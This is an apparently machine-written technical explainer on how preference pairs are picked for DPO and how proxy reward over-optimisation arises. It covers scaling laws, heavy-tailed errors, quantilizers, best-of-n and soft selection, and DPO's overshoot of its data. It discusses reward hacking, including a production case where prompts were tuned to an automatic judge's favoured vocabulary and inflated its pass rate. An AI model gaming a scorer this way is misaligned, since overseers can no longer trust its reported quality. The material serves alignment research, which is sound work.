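# Limiting how preference pairs are selected to reduce reward over-optimisation

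## How preference pairs are built, and what over-optimisation means

Large language models first learn to predict text, then go through post-training, which turns them into usable assistants. In one part of post-training, called preference training, developers take two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour that one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists this part alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Classic preference training has three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number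 for how good the response is.

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers now use a scoring model to label which response is better. Its scores are estimates, and a language model trained on them can learn their errors along with the preferences. Which of the available responses the developer picks may affect how many of these errors the language model learns.

### From one prompt to one pair

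The developer starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue, and samples n responses to it, usually from the model about to be trained. These responses form the candidate pool. A scorer then gives each one a number, the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that the developer cares about and cannot easily measure. The response with the highest proxy reward becomes the chosen response, which training should favour, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. The developer repeats this for many thousands of prompts and trains on the resulting pairs.

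*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese open models whose preference data still follow this rule closely. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rate each one from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on safety prompts. The top-rated response became the chosen one and the bottom-rated the rejected one. When responses tied, the developers drew one chosen response at random from the top group and up to two rejected responses from the bottom group. This gave 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. They then ran direct preference optimisation (DPO) on these pairs and used no reinforcement learning.

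The scorer here is a general-purpose model with written instructions (a "judge"), whereas other pipelines use a reward model trained on comparisons. The difference matters little here because both produce a proxy reward. Liu and colleagues kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap, meaning the difference in proxy reward between the chosen and the rejected response, was at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length, a known source of bias, from deciding the preference. No filter excludes chosen responses with the highest scores or rejected responses with the lowest, and the minimum gap favours pairs whose scores are far apart.

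These picks are more extreme when the pool is larger. The quantile position of a response is the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no scores tie, the best of four samples has an average quantile position of 0.8, and the best of 64 has one of about 0.98. Picking from four samples is therefore rather mild selection.

### What training does with the pair

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has some underlying reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

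P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is 2 points higher, its probability rises to about 88%.

To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Write y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The reward-model loss is then

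L_RM = −mean of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with the mean running over all pairs in the dataset. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make this number small, which pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of its rejected partner. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning then looks for a language model π_θ (π for "policy", θ for its parameters) that maximises

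mean of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the model itself generates the responses y. The reference model π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result: the best solution to the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

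r(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −mean of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

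Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of a response and the reference model's. When training starts, the two models are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.5, the value the LLM-jp-4 developers used, and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.41.

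This formula uses only which response won and which lost, not their proxy scores, so a chosen response whose high score was a mistake affects the model in the same way as one whose high score was correct. This problem did not arise in the same form in the original DPO pipeline, because Rafailov and colleagues assumed two sampled responses per prompt and a human label. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one came with automatic scoring and is not part of DPO itself.

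In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores new responses throughout training. In DPO on automatically scored data, it selects the pairs before training begins, and its mistakes then stay in the dataset. Developers can also use an existing scorer to pick pairs for training a new reward model. The scorer's mistakes may then pass into the new model's scores, and from there into any language model trained using those scores.

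### Proxy reward and gold reward

Measuring over-optimisation requires a second reward, treated as the truth, to compare with the proxy. The standard set-up comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. Its score is the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

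Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. Reward over-optimisation refers to the later part of that curve, where proxy reward keeps rising but gold reward stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and R(d) the gain in gold reward. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

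with coefficients a and b (they write α and β) that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a describes how much gold reward the early steps bring, and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat it up. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. More training data for the proxy gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

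For best-of-n the KL divergence needs no measurement, because it follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 0.64 for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so picking the top of four candidates is a small step on this scale. But the formula only covers returning one of the sampled responses. DPO on such picks isn't necessarily safe, because it changes the model's parameters and can move the model well beyond anything in the candidate pool.

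A stronger KL penalty also didn't help much. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward in their reinforcement-learning runs depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point and hardly at all on the penalty. Raising the penalty worked like stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

Their discussion of noise considers what happens if the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, with both the gold reward and the noise normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises linearly with the proxy reward, with a slope equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances. Some candidates score highly partly because of lucky noise, but more selection never lowers the expected gold reward, and the top-scored candidate remains the best choice. The observed fall in gold reward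 means that the errors must have some other shape or source. A rule that passes over the top-scored response can therefore improve the expected quality of the pick only where the proxy's errors are unusually bad among the highest-scored responses.

Two papers from 2026 revise these curves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a language model solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, its gain in the reward it optimises equals the penalty strength (β above) times the Jeffreys divergence between it and the reference model. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The paper presents this result as a correction to the older view that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The correction is smaller than it sounds, because the new formula reduces to the square root when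 rewards are normally distributed across the reference model's responses.

Their result on proxies is more relevant here. The gold reward lost by optimising a proxy depends on exp(error/β), where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Before normalisation, overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.25. Large positive errors therefore reduce the gold reward far more than their number would suggest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical optimum on a summarisation task and a safety task, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well below it. They excluded DPO because it has no explicit reward model, and left systematic biases in proxy rewards to future work.

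*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the model may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

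To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the statistical test could not distinguish the two. They only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and trained no language model on the rewards, so their law is weak evidence of what DPO would do with pairs from the same scorer.

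### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "over-optimisation" for several failures that need different remedies.

Gao and colleagues measured how optimisation exploits an explicit reward model. It finds responses that the reward model overrates, often because they look unlike anything in its training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted responses generated during reinforcement learning into supported and unsupported. A response was "supported" if every token was one that the reward model's training data made possible in that position. On comparisons between supported responses, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time. For unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, where chance would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so some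 of the difference may come from other changes in the later responses, but the pattern fits the usual explanation. In a DPO pipeline, the same weakness can affect selection, when an overrated candidate becomes the chosen response.

DPO can show a similar decline on a fixed dataset, even though it uses no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that response quality under DPO can peak and then fall, often within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. They suspect a different cause. A finite set of pairs leaves the DPO loss with many equally good solutions, and some of these give high probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

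In supervised learning, ordinary overfitting occurs when a model fits chance features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. It can affect a reward model as easily as a language model, and it usually gets worse with repeated passes over a small dataset. A decline that begins before the model has seen any pair twice must have an additional cause.

The obvious remedy for poorly selected pairs is to limit which responses can be selected. A ceiling keeps the chosen response's score below the extreme top, a floor keeps the rejected response's score above the extreme bottom, and a developer can also limit the gap between the two. The case for these limits is clearest for exploitation of an explicit reward model, because the errors enter through the scores. It is weaker for DPO's decline, which also occurs on human-labelled pairs that no reward model selected, and weaker still for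 overfitting, where the amount and variety of data probably matter more. A higher benchmark score after training cannot show whether the limits reduce any of these three problems, since it may come from cleaner labels or a change in response length. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that track both proxy and gold reward throughout optimisation, with and without the limits.

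## When the highest-scored response is the wrong one to choose

A response's proxy reward U is the sum of its true quality V and the scorer's error X. The developer sees only U. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and all three are measured from their averages, the noise formula of Gao and colleagues gives an expected quality of exactly half the proxy score. A response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average, and one that scores 6 points above average is on average 3 points better.

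In this case, a ceiling lowers quality without any benefit. The expected quality of the best of 64 samples is about 1.66 standard deviations of V above the average response, compared with about 1.12 for a random response from between the 90th and 98th percentiles of proxy reward. A developer who avoids the highest-scored responses therefore gives up about a third of the gain.

A ceiling can pay off only if very large errors are common enough, or if the largest errors fall on poor responses.

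### Very large errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A value ten standard deviations from the mean occasionally occurs under a heavy-tailed distribution, but practically never under a normal one.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the expected quality of responses that score above a threshold as the threshold rises, assuming that error and quality are independent. They prove that this expected quality grows without limit if quality has no upper limit and large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a normal distribution. They also prove that it falls back to the average of all responses if error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail. They call this second result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being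 a good one once it becomes a target.

A very high score requires high quality, a large error, or some of both. When errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is by far the most likely explanation, and it carries no information about quality. Picking the top-scored response is then like picking at random, but no worse, because independent errors can't push the expected quality of the pick below the average.

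A small calculation shows where in the score distribution the best choice might lie. It keeps quality normal with a standard deviation of 1, gives 99% of responses a normal error of the same size, and gives the other 1% an error ten times as large. (This mixture isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves similarly over the scores that matter.) Expected quality rises to about 1.9 at a score of 4.3, near the 99.5th percentile, and then drops to about 0.3 at a score of 6. At the 98th percentile it is only 1.5, so a ceiling there would exclude some of the best responses along with the worst. The chance that any response scores beyond the peak is about 2% in a pool of four and about 25% in a pool of 64, so a ceiling at the peak would rarely affect the choice in small pools.

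Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero. Such a model gives slightly more probability to responses with very high scores. If the scores are around t, raising their total probability to c/t adds about c to the average reward, and the KL penalty for doing so shrinks towards zero as t grows.

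Kwa and colleagues found little sign that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the chat model's average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, since best-of-60,000 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 10. The test measured proxy rewards rather than errors, it covered two models that are now old, and the search could have missed sequences with more extreme scores.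 Still, the results don't support a ceiling justified by heavy-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality. Errors may be largest on mediocre or bad responses, perhaps because the features that inflate the score also make the response worse. In that case, choosing the highest-scored response can lower quality even if the errors are not heavy-tailed. Suppose that only responses of middling quality have errors, and that these errors are normally distributed with mean zero and twice the standard deviation of quality. Then nearly all very high scores come from middling responses with large errors.

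### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses to a prompt are exploits: bad responses that the scorer rates above every other response. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 4.9% for n = 5, 47% for n = 64 and 87% for n = 200. These figures stay the same even if the scorer is perfect on the other 99% of responses.

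If each ordinary response has a quality equal to its quantile position and each exploit has a quality of zero, the expected quality of the best-of-n pick rises to 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.13 at n = 200. This reproduces the typical over-optimisation curve without any training. The exploits occupy the top percentile, so a pick from between the 90th and 98th percentiles is never an exploit and has an expected quality of 0.94.

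That "never" holds only if the developer knows each response's percentile among everything the model might produce, but in practice the developer knows only its rank in the pool. In a pool of 64, the band from the 90th to the 98th percentile corresponds roughly to the second- to sixth-highest scores. The second-highest-scored response is an exploit whenever the pool contains at least two exploits, which happens 13% of the time. A response picked at random from those five ranks is an exploit 3.3% of the time, still far below 47%. A pool of four is too small to have any ranks in that band.

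The result also depends on putting the ceiling in the right place. If exploits make up 3% of responses, they fill everything above the 97th percentile, and one in eight picks from the band is an exploit. If exploits make up 1% of responses but are scattered evenly through the top tenth of the scores, one in ten picks is an exploit with or without the ceiling.

### Quantilizers and the band

A developer who doesn't know where the exploits are can still limit how heavily selection concentrates on any response. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents one such proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. She was concerned about software agents that maximise a goal which leaves out something their operators care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process. Taylor proposed replacing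 the maximiser with a "quantilizer". A q-quantilizer, as defined in the LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization*, ranks the actions of some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

For language models, the base distribution is the model's own responses and the ranking is by proxy reward. With q = 0.1, the developer draws at random from the top tenth. The safety argument takes three lines. Let π(y) be the base model's probability of response y and Q(y) its probability of being the quantilizer's pick. Every response in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and every other response drops to zero, so

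Q(y) ≤ π(y)/q

Let c(y) be the harm that response y does, zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

expected harm of the pick ≤ (expected harm of a base response)/q

With q = 0.1, selection can make the expected harm at most ten times as large as it would be without selection. This bound holds whatever errors the scorer makes, and the developer does not need to know which responses are harmful. The same bound applies when selecting by rank, such as picking at random from the top 6 of 60 samples.

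Best-of-n has a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. It multiplies the density at quantile position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than n, so expected harm grows at most n-fold. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same worst-case bound, but the quantilizer's picks have a higher average quantile position (0.95 against 0.91). Best-of-200 is dangerous because its multiplier can reach 200.

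The argument carries over to a band. Draw at random from the responses between quantile positions a and b, and write w = b − a for the width. Probabilities inside the band rise by a factor of 1/w and all others drop to zero, so

expected harm of the pick = (harm contributed by responses inside the band)/w ≤ (expected harm of a base response)/w

For the band from 0.90 to 0.98, w is 0.08 and the factor is 12.5. This is a weaker guarantee than the factor of 10 for the whole top tenth, because the same probability is spread over fewer responses. But harm from responses above the ceiling no longer counts. The band is therefore better than the whole top tenth only if responses above the ceiling are more harmful on average than those inside the band.

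The table compares these rules in the exploit example, where quality runs from 0 to 1, and in the earlier case of normal errors, where quality is in standard deviations above average.

| Rule | Largest rise in any response's probability | Picks that are exploits | Expected quality, 1% exploits | Expected quality, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 5 times | 4.9% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 9.6% | 0.81 | 1.09 |
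| Best of 64 | 64 times | 47% | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| Best of 200 | 200 times | 87% | 0.13 | 1.94 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 10 times | 10% | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Random pick from the 90th to 98th percentile | 12.5 times | 0% | 0.94 | 1.12 |

Compared with picking from the whole top tenth, using a ceiling reduces the gain by about 10% when errors are normal, and removes every exploit when the exploits are where the developer expects them. That is a small loss to accept if exploits are plausible. However, most of the protection against large pools comes from spreading the picks over many responses, which a developer can do without a ceiling.

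Like the KL formula for best-of-n, these bounds cover only the picked response and not a model that DPO trains on such picks.

### Tests without training

Researchers have tested selection on its own, by returning the selected response to the user and training nothing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far the best-of-N pick falls short of a good comparison model π*. Their answer depends on coverage, here meaning how well the base model's samples represent the responses that π* would give. They measure it by a number C, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π*. A large C means that the base model rarely produces the good responses. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, and R_max the top of the reward scale. Up to a constant factor,

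shortfall ≤ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √N · ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by up to N, as described in the previous section. The mean squared error on the responses it picks is therefore at most N · ε², and the second term is the square root of this bound, √N · ε. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.1 for a pool of 4 and 0.4 for a pool of 64.

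Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls for ε = 0.01 are about 0.046 and 0.01, respectively. Best-of-N comes close to the optimum only when no response is much more probable under π* than under the base model.

The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a cut-off λ and a strength β. It drops every response that scores below λ and weights the rest by (score − λ)/β. The rule sets no explicit cap, and the highest-scored response still gets the largest weight. But because the weight rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, no response's probability grows by more than a factor of about R_max/β. This gives the same kind of protection as a quantilizer, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows.

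Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers, measuring true quality by whether the answer was correct. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and drew pools from them. They paired one base model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to plain sampling, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but kept N fixed.

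In ten of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, the top-scored of 8,192 responses was more often correct on average than an ordinary sample. Both exceptions involved the smallest reward model. No one builds preference pairs from pools nearly that large, so the top-scored response in a small pool is probably a sound choice when the reward model is decent and the questions have definite answers.

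Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested a softer kind of selection. Soft best-of-n samples n responses with scores r₁ to rₙ and returns response i with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ))

At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With a moderate λ, higher-scored candidates are still more likely to be selected, but a single overrated candidate is no longer certain to be. Developers can use the same rule to pick chosen responses for training.

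Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the situation a ceiling is meant for. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then set true quality equal to the score except among the top-scored responses, where quality fell as the score rose. When this affected the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n, starting from pools of about 50 responses. They did not try a hard ceiling, which should suit this set-up at least as well. The result shows that errors confined to the top are enough to make best-of-n the wrong rule. Because the experimenters chose where to put the errors, we still don't know from this experiment whether real errors are confined to the top.

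In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model fitted to human preferences as the gold reward. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by this model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n showed over-optimisation, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak gold reward and stayed there. Where a proxy was at odds with the gold reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

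Finding the right λ requires gold scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues raise λ until, among the responses the rule picks, a higher proxy percentile no longer goes with higher gold reward. They suggest getting the gold scores from a stronger judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Setting a ceiling also requires gold scores, because the percentile at which quality begins to fall can't be found from proxy scores alone. A developer with enough gold scores to find that percentile could also use them to improve the scorer.

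The most detailed recent test is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers added controlled errors to the simulator, either noise in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. The gold reward was the score from the same simulator without these errors. They ran each of 60 task variants ten times.

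On some tasks, larger pools reduced safe completion. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, with the over-responsive arm, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such cases because they show the effect strongly. Averaged over all tasks and all three errors, safe completion still rose from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% when the top-scored of 75 movements was chosen.

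Soft selection from 75 candidates did somewhat better than always taking the top one:

| Error in the scorer | Top-scored movement | Best soft setting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 4.3 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 4.4 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 1.3 |

Each error type had a different best setting, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit. These gains are modest and may overstate what a developer would get, because Khattar and colleagues compared several settings on the same 600 episodes per error type. With that many episodes, a difference of a few points can arise by chance. Even with an error-free scorer, always choosing the highest-scored of 75 candidates gave 49.8% safe completion, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty scorers. The score covers only the next five control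 steps, so some of the benefit of soft selection may be unrelated to the errors the experimenters introduced.

Filtering on the score's safety component did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues kept only movements that the scorer predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most progress. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe movements chosen this way rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

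### When common responses are overrated

So far the worst errors have sat on rare responses with very high scores. If they sit on common responses instead, limits on selection can fail completely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
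|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The proxy scores b, d and e correctly and c nearly correctly. Its one serious error is giving the highest score to a, which is worthless and makes up half of the model's outputs. As a result, even the smallest pools lower the average true reward, which is 0.31 without selection. Best-of-4 returns a whenever at least one of the four samples is a, which happens 94% of the time, and the average drops to 0.05.

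Wahi also tried a bounded method, which can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a set limit. The limit helped in a companion example where the proxy overrated the two rarest outputs. There, the bounded method finished with a true reward of 0.60, while best-of-n eventually fell towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrated output a, the bounded method ended at 0.04, far below where it started. Output a was already common, so a small shift was enough to cause this drop.

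Quantilizers and bands also fail here. Output a has the highest score and half the probability, so it fills every quantile position from 0.5 upwards. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns it every time, and so does a pick from between the 90th and 98th percentiles. The harm bound still holds, but it is useless because ten times a base rate of 50% is more than 100%. Only a ceiling at the median would exclude output a and leave c as the highest-scored option, and nobody would set one there without already knowing about the error.

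The example contains no language model, and Wahi doesn't claim that real scorers err in this way on half of all responses. But it breaks an assumption on which quantilizers depend. The LessWrong post illustrates this assumption with a teacher who writes a reward function. The teacher may forget to penalise some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption is doubtful for scorers of language models. A preference for long answers, for example, can inflate the scores of a large share of the pool. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automatic judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A ceiling would remove the few answers that use the favoured words most, but leave others that also use them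 heavily.

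## What DPO learns from the pairs it is given

The trained model's output depends on which responses are selected for the pairs and on how DPO uses them. DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses rather than simply copying the chosen ones. With common settings, the training target is well beyond the typical chosen response, in the direction away from the rejected ones.

### The distribution DPO aims for

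Fix one prompt. Suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution p_w, that rejected ones come from a distribution p_l, and that the developer draws the two independently. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the DPO loss is then lowest at

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p_w(y)/p_l(y))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one".

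A short argument gives the same result. Take any two responses a and b. The dataset contains a as chosen and b as rejected with frequency p_w(a)·p_l(b), and the reverse with frequency p_w(b)·p_l(a). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a beats b:

odds = (p_w(a)/p_l(a)) / (p_w(b)/p_l(b))

In the DPO loss, the difference between two responses' implicit rewards predicts which one wins. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a loss of this kind is lowest when the predicted difference equals the log of the true odds. This holds for every pair if the implicit reward of each response is log(p_w(y)/p_l(y)) plus a constant. The implicit reward is also β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), so dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the formula.

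If the chosen response is the best of five samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample, the chosen density at quantile u is 5u⁴ and the rejected density is 1, the same as the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, so the target is proportional to u⁴⁰, which is the distribution of the best of 41 samples. DPO therefore overshoots its data, because the target's median is at the 98.3rd percentile and the median chosen response is at the 87th.

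How far it overshoots depends on β. Pan and colleagues point out that at β = 1 the target is the chosen distribution itself, but they report that developers often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which bad responses fill the top 1% of the scores.

| β | The target equals best-of-n with n = | Median percentile | KL divergence from the reference | Exploits, if they fill the top 1% |
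|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 87.1 | 0.81 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 92.6 | 1.31 | 8.6% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 98.3 | 2.74 | 34% |
| 0.03 | about 134 | 99.5 | 3.91 | 74% |

At β = 0.1, exploits make up less than 5% of the chosen responses but a third of the target model's responses. Expected quality in that example falls from 0.78 for the chosen data to 0.64 for the target model. The model that fits the dataset perfectly behaves like selection from a pool of 41, even though the actual pool of five looks like mild selection and the dataset would pass most inspections.

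The target also depends on how the rejected responses are selected. Suppose the developer chooses the best response from one pool of n and rejects the worst from another. The ratio p_w/p_l becomes (u/(1 − u))ⁿ⁻¹, which grows without limit near the highest scores because the worst response in a pool almost never scores that high. For pools of four and any β up to 3, the formula no longer gives a proper distribution, and the target concentrates on the highest scores. Randomly selected rejected responses prevented this because some of them had high scores.

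### When the higher score always wins

In the best-of-five example, the random rejected response outscores the chosen one in a sixth of the pairs. Developers usually take both responses from one pool so that the chosen one always scores higher. The two draws are then no longer independent, which creates a more basic problem.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a response y that is always preferred to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the difference in rewards is infinite. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. So the KL penalty, which β is meant to control, has no effect on the policy that training would eventually reach.

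The DPO loss on a single pair is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, and it keeps falling as m grows without ever reaching a minimum. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At β = 0.5, the same margin requires a factor of only about 22,000. A larger β therefore means that the model moves less for a given fall in the loss, but it does not set a point at which the model should stop.

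Human labels can cause the same problem. If people prefer y to y′ 80% of the time, three labels will all favour y in about half of cases, and most datasets have only one label per pair. Collecting more human labels would eventually reveal the 80% rate and give DPO a finite target, whereas a fixed scorer would give the same label every time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the classic procedure avoids the worst of this by accident. In theory, a separately trained reward model would also give infinite rewards to responses that always win, but in practice developers regularise it, so it underfits and its rewards stay moderate. The KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning step can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, which leaves early stopping as the remaining safeguard and makes the number of training steps part of the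 model's specification.

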